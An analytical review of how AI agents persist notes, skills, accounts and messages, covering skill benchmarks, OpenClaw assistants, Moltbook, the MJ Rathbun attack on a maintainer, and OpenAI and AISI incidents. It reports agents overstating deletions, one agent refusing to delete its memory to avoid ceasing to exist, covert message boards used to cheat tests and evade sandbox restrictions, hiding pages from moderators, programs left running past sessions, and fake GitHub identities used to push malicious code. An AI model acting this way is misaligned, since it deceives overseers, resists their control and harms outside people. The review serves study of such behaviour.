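Agents sometimes write notes about things they haven't yet seen. Claude Fable 5, playing Pokémon FireRed, mentioned Oak's Parcel in its notes 141 turns before the item appeared in the game. *The Brave Wanderer*, another post by the hobbyist who replicated Anthropic's run, attributes this to walkthroughs in the model's training data. The note was correct, but in a modified game, where items and characters may be elsewhere, an agent that did this would write false notes.

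The Minecraft team had some protection against false reports because its members read one another's messages. One second after burning to death, an agent reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient the team badly needed. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In another case, an agent's program sent a message announcing a success that hadn't happened, and the agent itself withdrew the message two minutes later. When an agent plays Pokémon alone, nobody else checks its claims unless the scaffold adds a critic, and critics make mistakes too. According to Zhang's page, the critic in the Blue run wrote its walkthroughs from memory, and they were often wrong or incomplete.

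### Do self-written skills help?

In an early informal test described in *Research Notes*, a hobbyist let Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 attach permanent labels to places on the map while playing Pokémon Red. With the labels, Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, though the benefits were "immediate but marginal".

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test outside games in *SkillsBench*. They define a skill as a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of job. By spring 2026 people had published about two million of them. Li and colleagues ran agents on 87 professional tasks, such as analysing financial filings or estimating flood risk, with and without skills that human experts had selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model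 and scaffold.

For three of the combinations, they also tested skills that the agents wrote themselves. One session read the task and wrote the skill, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then did the task with only that skill.

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
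| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. How much worse is less certain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered performance by only 1.3 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then read a sample of the runs to find out why. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs they read, the agent never mentioned the skills it had written, so the skills can't have caused those results. With Claude Code, writing skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. In one run, it produced a correct 3D file in the first session but left it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task in that session. The run ended while it was still writing the skill.

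Other skills did harm because the agents trusted them. One included a "critical gotcha" that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, along with a script to convert them. In both sessions that received the skill, the agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's checker later began to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is not clear-cut. The best result for a self-written skill is also doubtful. The session that produced the skill took place in the same environment as the test, and the skill listed exactly which components to fix, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable method.

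The agents wrote their skills at different points, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Voyager's. Voyager's scaffold saved a program only after it had worked in the game, whereas the SkillsBench agents had to write instructions before attempting the task, with no result to check them against.

Later work supports this explanation. *Skill∞* (2026) tested a method that automatically improves skills from a generic starting text, on the same benchmark. Agents succeeded on 42.9% of tasks with ordinary self-written skills, 45.5% without skills, 56.4% with curated skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. Machine-written instructions can therefore work better than the ones experts choose, though a single untested draft usually does not.

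In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), feedback on finished work also made self-written notes useful to agents handling requests from simulated bank customers. The agents could save a lesson only after a conversation had ended and they had learned whether they had succeeded. The scaffold discarded anything they tried to save earlier, to keep confident mistakes out of the memory. After a failure, an agent could write down what to avoid but not its guess at the right answer. With these rules, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as without a memory, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct solution after each failure.

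The 2.6 figure overstates the memory system's benefit because each agent attempted every task four times, so once it had a solution, it only had to find it again on the next attempt. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the system. Still, the agents achieved the smaller gain with feedback only on whether they had succeeded or failed, which many real deployments could provide.

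Karten and colleagues automated what Zhang had done by hand. At regular intervals, their scaffold has the model reread its recent play, look for signs of failure such as walking in circles, and edit its own prompt, helpers, skills and notes. In Pokémon Emerald, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached all 31 milestones this way for a median cost of $130. Without any memory or skills, it reached 98% of them for $215. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash hardly benefited, reaching at best 80% of the milestones for $42, compared with 77% for $30 without memory or skills. Flash-Lite, the smallest, did worse with them, falling from 20% to between 3% and 13%. An agent has to be fairly capable to benefit from its own notes, and a weak one may do better without them.

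In Pokémon Red, agents that began a new game with the helpers and notes from an earlier run, and kept revising them, needed fewer button presses to reach every milestone than agents that started with nothing. A later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, applies the method to 25 games from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and reports that 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills. The post lists stricter checking of the evidence behind each edit as the next improvement.

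Even with a good skill available, an agent has to load it at the right moment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with the same curated skills in three settings: the agents had to load all of them, could choose which to load, or had to pick them out from among irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially from the first setting to the third. In SkillsBench, agents seldom had trouble finding the curated skills, but they were given only the few that belonged to their task. An agent that saves notes for months and never deletes any is closer to the third setting, because it has to pick out the useful notes from everything it has saved.

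## Personal assistants that run day and night: files and social accounts

A game-playing agent needs its notes only until the game ends, but a personal assistant's owner leaves it running and expects it to remember what they asked for last month. OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread quickly in early 2026, lets people run such an assistant on their own computer. Its agents are useful evidence because anyone can read their default instructions, which include a good deal about writing things down.

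### A computer, a folder and a timer

The computer can be an old laptop, like the one Mairn (2026) describes in *Three Agents In*, which has had an agent on it continuously since 25 February 2026. Mairn installed OpenClaw twenty minutes after reinstalling Linux, and two days later was messaging the agent from a phone through Telegram. Mairn had run OpenClaw before, but the reinstallation wiped the drive and all evidence of the earlier agent. By October the publisher O'Reilly was offering Smith's *Zero to Agent in 30 Minutes* (2026), a guide to setting up an assistant.

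OpenClaw keeps a folder of text files that give the agent its identity, instructions and memory. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of six such agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, a new agent starts with a scripted conversation about its name, its personality and some facts about its owner. The owner's answers go into the files, and OpenClaw includes the main files in every prompt.

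| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | The agent's personality, values and name |
| USER.md | Facts about the owner |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on the tools and the particular computer |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for regular wake-ups |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions |
| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day |

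The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

An OpenClaw agent that keeps a diary is following its instructions. In *AGENTS.md*, the template for those instructions, the developers tell the agent that it starts each session fresh and relies on its files for continuity. They tell it to write down decisions, lessons and mistakes, and to review its daily notes every few days and copy anything worth keeping into long-term memory. One line reads "'Mental notes' don't survive session restarts. Files do." An older copy of the template, from when OpenClaw had a different name, has the same line. Shortly before shortening a full context window, the scaffold also gives the agent an extra turn to save important information.

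Two kinds of timer let the agent act when nobody has messaged it. A heartbeat prompts it, every 30 minutes by default, to work through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a set phrase that the owner never sees. A cron job, named after a standard scheduling program, runs a specific task at a scheduled time, such as a briefing at seven every morning. The template allows an agent to organise its memory, update documentation and save its own changes to a code repository without asking, but the agent is supposed to ask before sending an email or posting publicly.

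Finally, the owner connects the agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. The agent receives messages through these apps and can also use them to contact its owner first.

### Six agents in a research lab

Shapira and colleagues ran their agents at Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and a virtual machine that ran around the clock. The team gave the agents far more freedom than OpenClaw's defaults allow and let people other than their owners talk to them, which OpenClaw advises against. The team was looking for failures, so the study is better evidence of what agents can leave behind than of how often they do.

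The AI Village's operators supplied every agent's email account, while Bau Lab encouraged its agents to open their own with the provider ProtonMail. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the lab's web page about its agents, presents this as the agents' own initiative: "Nobody told them how. They figured it out."

The paper, however, reports that Ash couldn't register by itself and needed the researchers' help. Ash then couldn't log in to ProtonMail through its browser, so the researchers switched to command-line email programs and got them working step by step with help from Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Ash's first email arrived the next day.

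The researchers also arranged the agents' first contacts by giving them the names of lab members and telling them to send greetings. Mira's profile on the lab's page describes "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". Mira may have overdone it, but it started emailing because it was told to, which a reader of the profile wouldn't know.

The agents did little without instructions. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents hardly ever used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal. Instead, the agents asked their owners for detailed directions, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. The reason was partly technical, because cron jobs often failed to run until an update on 10 February. But throughout the study, agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owners told them to.

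### 707 edits, but fewer files

Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an interactive page based on the study's logs, counts 707 edits that Ash, Doug and Mira made to text files over 22 days and 335 sessions. The page's introduction mistakenly describes these as 707 files. The counter further down labels them as edits, and the underlying record lists every write or edit separately.

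Seventy-one of the edits were to MEMORY.md. Each agent has one such file, so those edits involved at most three files. The three agents therefore wrote at most 639 different files in all. The real number is probably far lower, because agents also add to their daily logs and checklists repeatedly.

The agents made about two edits per session on average, and they changed their long-term memory in at most 71 of the 335 sessions. Only 77 of the edits came from the sessions behind the paper's case studies, so most were made in everyday use, though people also made many requests there.

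The files in the table and the daily logs come from the set-up. The agents added other files, often because someone asked them to. Natalie Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a separate memory file that grew with every exchange. This persistence was ordered, but not by the agents' owner, and the agents didn't tell the owner about the files.

Agents also responded to small requests by setting up permanent processes. A researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and check that it stayed current. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When a researcher asked Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, Flux scheduled a job to check for new ones indefinitely. The programs did what was asked, but nobody had asked for anything permanent, and they could have kept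 using the owner's computer long after anyone needed them.

During their exchange, which lasted about an hour, Ash and Flux also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a skill. The researcher had invited this by opening the exchange with a question about agent coordination.

A few long documents are the best candidates for unprompted persistence. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Doug and Mira wrote a joint essay of 44,000 bytes, or roughly 7,000 words, on how autonomous agents think. Doug also devised "The Callosum", a framework for communication between agents. According to Bau Lab, no researcher prompted any of these.

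Even if that is right, the template includes an instruction to write down significant thoughts and opinions, so "invited" is the safer grade. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because the page that makes it confuses edits with files, and the paper found that the same agents seldom started anything without instructions. Someone could settle this by checking the lab's published session logs for what came just before each document.

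### What survived deletion

An agent can say it has changed its memory without having done so. After a discussion with Doug, Mira announced that it would stop carrying out file requests from one researcher. Shapira and colleagues found no trace of this policy in Mira's memory files, so a new session probably couldn't have known about it.

Ash overstated what it had deleted. When someone asked it to delete an email containing a secret, Ash found that it had no tool for doing so. With the requester's approval, it wiped its own email set-up instead and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on ProtonMail's server, where Ash's owner could read it, and the owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand. Another time, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone", but the names were still in the session's context window.

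During that argument, an upset researcher demanded that Ash delete MEMORY.md. Ash first offered to do so, then refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused when another agent argued that wiping a memory isn't the same as dying. The refusal resembles the self-protection that Omohundro predicted, although Ash was working from a template that describes the files as its continuity, and it agreed in the same argument to leave the server for good.

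Within a week Ash deleted the file after all, along with its other text files. A researcher whom it mistook for its owner had told it to delete them all, including its memory, its character and its records of the people it had dealt with. Ash also took a new name, Amber, and accepted new instructions about who was in charge. Its earlier refusal therefore depended at least partly on who was asking, which counts against a fixed drive to preserve itself.

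The lab's sources date this episode to 10 or 11 February. They include three full versions of MEMORY.md, one from 4 February and two written ten minutes apart during the takeover. In the last version, the agent is still called Amber and the intruder still controls the contents, so it isn't a recovery, though it looks like one. Ash got its old name back in a separate session. The logs of that session show no rewrite of MEMORY.md, so it is unclear how much of the old memory returned. Ash kept its files under version control, which normally preserves earlier versions and may have helped.

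Ash lost less of what it had outside the folder. It still had a working email account and its contacts on 19 February, when it emailed its full mailing list because it had again mistaken someone for its owner. It also still had an account on Moltbook, though the site had temporarily suspended it.

### Getting onto Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post, but humans can read it. People built it for agents, unlike the message boards that some agents have set up without permission.

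For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) observed Moltbook and similar sites for a month while running their own agents there. They describe the participants as personal assistants, coding agents and creative tools whose operators had configured them to join in when idle. An agent's presence on Moltbook is therefore usually evidence that its owner wanted it there.

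*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains agent profiles that record whether someone has "claimed" the agent, along with the owner's handle on X, formerly Twitter. This suggests that an agent could register first and a human would then confirm ownership through an X account.

Owners also asked for specific posts. Ash wrote about wiping its email because its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. An unrelated agent later listed Ash among its "arrests" for stealing credentials, a misleading record that neither Ash nor its owner controlled. Shapira and colleagues describe another of Ash's posts, which named six researchers without their consent, as autonomous. But they trace it to the same case study as the requested post, so someone may have asked for it too.

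### How many agents there were

Published figures for Moltbook differ greatly. The table includes figures from Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (*From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, 2026), who used a public dataset from the site's first twelve days.

| Source | Period | Agents | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | January to February 2026 | 167,963 registered | 23,980 |
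| Abolhasani and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | About 39,700 in the data | 290,251 |
| Shapira and colleagues | "First weeks" | 2.6 million registered | Not given |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | 175,886 that posted | 2,615,098 |

Much of the difference comes from whether researchers counted agents that registered or agents that posted. Registering takes one action, and most agents apparently did nothing more. If 2.6 million agents registered and 175,886 posted, the share that posted was about one in fifteen. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the archive missed some posts.

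Chen and colleagues must have taken their count very early, since Gautam and colleagues report more than a million registrations within the first week. Chen and colleagues also report that the total later passed 2.8 million.

The archive is also incomplete because Gautam and colleagues' program requested 50 posts every two minutes, so it could collect at most 36,000 a day. On 9 February agents published 371,085 posts, and the program collected fewer than a tenth of them. It probably collected nearly all posts in March and April, when agents published a median of 20,421 a day. The gaps in comments are larger. The program started collecting comments only on 2 February, and it has none for about three quarters of the posts that received them. As a result, the 78-day archive has only 1.2 million comments, while the twelve-day dataset has 1.8 million.

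The number of human owners is harder to establish, but it should be well below the number of registrations because one person can run many agents. Counting the different X handles in the archive would give a rough estimate of the number of owners of claimed agents. Gautam and colleagues withheld the data on which agents follow one another, partly because it might reveal which groups belong to the same operator.

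It is also uncertain how much of the content is the agents' own. Gautam and colleagues describe all of it as the work of autonomous agents, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports a huge amount of activity by humans pretending to be AI. In the archive, 64% of posts matched search patterns for cryptocurrency, and in 14% an agent had reused one of its own titles. The patterns are crude, but people have an obvious motive to have agents promote a coin, so the number of posts is poor evidence that agents acted on their own initiative.

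### How long accounts and contacts lasted

Agents were still posting on Moltbook in April, at roughly a twentieth of the 9 February peak. The totals don't show how long a typical account stayed active, because a steady stream of newcomers could produce the same totals as a group of regulars. The archive dates each post, so researchers could measure this by following individual agents.

On other platforms, accounts often ended because the site shut down. More than 130 platforms for agents appeared within weeks of Moltbook's launch, and Chen and colleagues found that at least 40% stopped working shortly afterwards. Some left an empty site, and others left a web address that was up for sale.

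An agent called ColonistOne had registered on more than 130 platforms, far more than any agent in the AI Village. It used its experience to compare them, dividing them into "places", where participants have real discussions, and "forms", where agents submit text and get no meaningful response. This suggests it wasn't collecting accounts for their own sake, but without its instructions we can't tell whether the survey was its own idea. The accounts were worth little as resources. Several platforms existed for agents to trade or hire one another, but Chen and colleagues put the total value of transactions at effectively zero dollars.

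Abolhasani and colleagues tested whether agents on Moltbook kept returning to the same partners. They sampled 4,434 posts with 50,338 comments and looked for comments that explicitly asked the original poster to respond. Where such requests appeared, the poster and another agent were more likely to reply to each other repeatedly. The data covers only twelve days, and the sample left out threads with fewer than five comments.

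The measurements are also unreliable. A keyword search found that 76.4% of posts had requests for a reply under them, while two methods that used language models put the share at 12.7% and 15.6%. The dataset doesn't include the agents' prompts, so it can't show whether some agents replied repeatedly because their owners told them to.

Chen and colleagues give a clearer example of agents using one another's work. After one agent published a warning about a vulnerability in a shared skill, another built and released a checking tool within 24 hours, and others suggested improvements.

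Chen and colleagues are less convincing about memory. They found that many agents had arrived at similar systems, with a long-term file, daily logs, notes on tools and separate skills, and they describe "Text > Brain" as a norm of the community. But OpenClaw sets up this system, and its template contains the phrase "Text > Brain". They acknowledge that shared defaults may explain part of the similarity, but the defaults probably explain most of it.

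### MJ Rathbun and the refused code

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

The agent, MJ Rathbun, used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. It proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, so Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, routinely closed the proposal. The agent then researched Shambaugh, published about 1,100 words on its own website accusing the maintainer of prejudice, and replied to the closure with a link.

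A later post on The Shamblog reconstructs the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch, and an apology followed before the stretch ended. The agent left the attack online and kept blogging and submitting code to other projects.

To outside observers, an agent appeared to have set up its own public platform and used it to retaliate. Its operator then came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published much of the operator's statement.

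| What the agent did | What the operator says about it |
|---|---|
| Ran a website with a blog | Told it to create the site and blog frequently about its work |
| Checked GitHub day and night | Told it to set reminders for almost everything and manage them itself |
| Answered maintainers without approval | Usually told it "you respond, dont ask me" |
| Published the attack | Did not order it or read it beforehand |
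| Apologised | Told it to be more professional after it reported negative feedback |

If the operator's account is true, the operator ordered the website, the blog and the schedule. The operator had also told the agent to document its engagement on GitHub, and a post about a refused contribution fits that instruction. The agent's own addition was to make the post an attack. OpenClaw's template tells agents to ask before posting in public, but the operator had reversed that precaution.

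The agent's personality file may explain the tone. In its opening lines, the agent is described as important and a "scientific programming God". The instructions include "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and one not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the tricks people normally use to get a model to misbehave.

It is unclear who wrote parts of the file. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The operator may have written them, or the agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook. If the agent added them, it left itself lasting instructions that shaped its behaviour in later sessions.

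Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, mainly because it was active for a long unbroken stretch, produced long posts quickly, and made factual errors in them. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since nobody can verify an anonymous statement and there are no logs beyond GitHub. The remaining 5% is for a human posing as an agent. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though this may include people who told their agents what to post.

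The operator had reasons to play down their own role. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", and notes that the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The agent's comments don't clarify the operator's role much. In one, it wrote that the advice to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, which matches the operator's account, but it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice.

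Before the agent went offline, a post titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out" appeared under its name, containing most of its personality file. The post resembles the farewell messages in the Village, but it is not known whether the operator asked for it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of what it had done.

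## Message boards that nobody asked for

MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for the agent's website, blog and schedule. But in spring and summer 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were training or testing left behind messages, files and accounts that, as far as anyone knows, no human had asked for.

The agents in these cases had narrow tasks, such as finding a statistic or breaking into a practice system, and mostly had hours or days to finish them, so the cases can't show what an agent does in an open-ended deployment lasting months. But some of the logs include the agents' written reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. The OpenAI cases are also unusual because the company had set up its systems to prevent this kind of posting. Agents in several of these tests got around restrictions and broke into outside companies' systems, most seriously those of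 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Posts on a German wiki

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German wiki for software developers, and people had edited it only about 20 times in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents there and on a few other sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number on DSEwiki alone at roughly 17,000.

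The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, they believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question. A break of about 43 minutes followed, in which they could search the web and run experiments but didn't know what the next question would be. OpenAI meant them to read the internet without writing to it. An agent could save a lot of time if another agent had already posted the answer.

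The first posts on DSEwiki, on 24 May, listed links useful for the tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, notes that a human moderator cleaned up some of this apparent spam on 2 June. On 16 June the agents began to write to each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Some impersonated the site's moderators. Posting stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

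Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names that the agents gave themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several agents can choose the same one. The names averaged only about five posts each, so few can have become lasting identities. The posts were largely about looking up data, which fits a web-research task better than the test of hacking ability that Ars Technica says this probably was.

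On 19 June an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last, and posted a notice telling readers where to look "if this page vanishes". Few agents in any setting have taken such a deliberate step to preserve a record. But the page was about construction wages and its title ended in "Live", so the agent was probably protecting answers that others needed that day.

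The ZZZ name could only delay deletion. Most of the posts survived because the wiki software keeps every edit longer than 64 characters in its history, even after someone deletes the page. Von Arx and colleagues used that history to rebuild the deleted pages.

### What the investigators saw and what they inferred

Von Arx and colleagues could read the posts and see when the agents made them, but had no access to the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds. They call their account of events a best guess.

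| What they saw | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| The agents called themselves OpenAI agents | OpenAI was running them internally |
| The agents exchanged questions and answers | They were colluding to do better on their tasks |
| Visits from OpenAI-related addresses began on 21 June, and posting stopped the next day | OpenAI found the board and intervened |

OpenAI confirmed the first inference a day after the report appeared. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

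They also found that agents had set up regular signals to discover when the system would terminate them. The signals could reflect concern for survival, but an agent with a time limit also has a practical reason to find out how long it has left, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which motive the agents had.

It is also unclear how so many agents found one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that new agents started out knowing where to look. If so, deleting every page would not have removed that knowledge. The flurry in July fits this idea because it came after more than a week of silence and was on a different topic, but the later agents may equally have found the wiki the same way the earlier ones did.

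Outsiders found this board because they went looking for agents on the internet. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks. The company then set up a framework for disclosing such incidents, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers its first six reports. The known cases therefore reflect what outsiders looked for and what OpenAI disclosed, and are probably incomplete.

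### The board in the package store

The evidence about motives is much better for another board, which agents built inside OpenAI's own systems. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. OpenAI intended them to work alone, but they shared the store, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. METR found that agents noticed traces of one another's activity there before they began to communicate on purpose.

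OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. In its reasoning, the agent doubted that this would work. By 4 July agents were using the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI erased the board when it rebuilt the store, before the people handling the outage understood what the board was.

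OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon some agents were exchanging messages through the store again. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of that exchange, started the board that became the main one. The erasure was an accidental experiment, because the new agents could not have copied the old messages from the store. They may still have learned the habit in training, since erasing the store did not change the model. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

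The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It was taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain hidden text, the flag. PHASEONE10841 concluded that the flaw it was given could not yield the flag and left a message in the store asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found the board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

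By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, and 19,000 asked questions or made requests. Many were about ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had solved. The board therefore mostly attracted agents that were stuck. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction used the board, and some of those that found it refused to join in.

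The messages' names began with "zz". METR believes the agents chose such names because their usual tool listed the store's contents in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names first. The agents on the wiki had put Zs at the front of a page name so that a moderator would get to it last.

### Notes to oneself and notes to others

OpenAI says that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file outside its sandbox, usually as external memory. Other agents then found it and realised they could collaborate in the same place. On this account, the boards were unplanned and grew out of the same need for external memory as the memory files in the AI Village.

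The two beginnings that OpenAI and METR describe in detail don't follow that pattern. The agent that wrote the note of 12 May was trying to get a file from other agents, and PHASEONE10841 was trying to get ideas from them. These cases don't contradict OpenAI's claim that the pattern was usual, but OpenAI hasn't published how many boards began each way.

Once the board existed, it served as memory. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset to an earlier state. METR explains that a reset also rolled back the agent's memory but left its posts on the board. The agent could then read those posts to learn what it had been doing.

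### How a convention outlived its author

The board began as a single list, which soon became very long. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages, and announced this on the board. No agent ever used that mailbox, but the habit of creating them spread to many agents.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had trouble with the length of the list and came up with the same solution, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It created an inbox and posted a note asking others to reply there. A few minutes later it tried to answer 23619B, an agent with the same task, found that 23619B had no inbox, and went back to the main list. 23619B took around five hours to send something to the new inbox, and later made one of its own.

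Other agents then adopted the idea. One looked at a third agent's inbox seven minutes after that agent created it, and reasoned that an inbox would be quicker to read than the whole board. It then made its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

A new agent could learn the convention without dealing with its inventor, because the folder's name contained the word "inbox" and the owner's name, and the messages inside showed how to use it. The folders and messages stayed in the store even after the agents that made them stopped running. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR doesn't know why. Agents continued to use the board, but less than before. They had shared 5,161 identifiable files by the end of 13 July,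 and they added almost 700 more in the following days.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's identity. Agents then began to attach cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that the same agent had written a series of messages. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A different set of agents later discovered the board and copied the practice. METR did not follow this up because it happened after the period that OpenAI had asked it to examine. METR also found one agent that appeared to accept a signed message as authorisation without checking the signature.

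Agents handed over work as well as habits. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The newcomer asked for PHASEONE10841's full notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer read that its "predecessor" had already inspected some source code, decided not to repeat the inspection, and went on to direct hundreds of agents. Because the newcomer had asked for the notes, the file counts as ordered persistence rather than an agent providing for its own succession, although the order came from another agent.

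In one case, other agents carried out an idea that its author abandoned. An agent called 49903 proposed that agents leave programs running to report to the board on how the test graded them. The agents would have stopped by then, so they could not benefit from the reports. Several others tried it as their budgets ran out, and some of the reports arrived. Agent 49903 deleted its own program a few minutes before submitting its work because it decided that the risk to its task was too great.

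Agents in the AI Village, by contrast, rarely opened the handbooks and histories they wrote. The difference probably has more to do with the setting than with the quality of the records. Hundreds of agents in the package store were stuck on similar problems at the same time, and a message there could help with their next step. They were also already searching the store, so they found the board without having to remember it existed.

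### GitHub accounts left for other agents

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, found agents passing on accounts as well as messages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of simulated hacking exercises with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

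The agents in this case were meant to have internet access. AISI wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and OpenAI also describes the access as intentional. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, because AISI had not thought this instruction necessary. The accounts they created without being asked were therefore less clearly forbidden than the messages in OpenAI's package store, although GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

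Most of the activity came from a single Mythos 5 agent that was trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it created a GitHub account, then created a second one under a different identity to endorse the first account's code. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. After someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code.

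These identities resemble the accounts that an agent might gather for general use, but each had a specific job in the attack. An extra reviewer, for example, is useful only if there is something to review. The agent was willing to replace an identity once people distrusted it, which suggests that it valued the accounts for their immediate use.

AISI also reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and other things it had left behind, and later agents found and followed them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the credentials outlasted the session that created them. In the Village, an agent lost an account when it stopped noting it down, whereas here an agent could take over an account it had never opened if it found the instructions.

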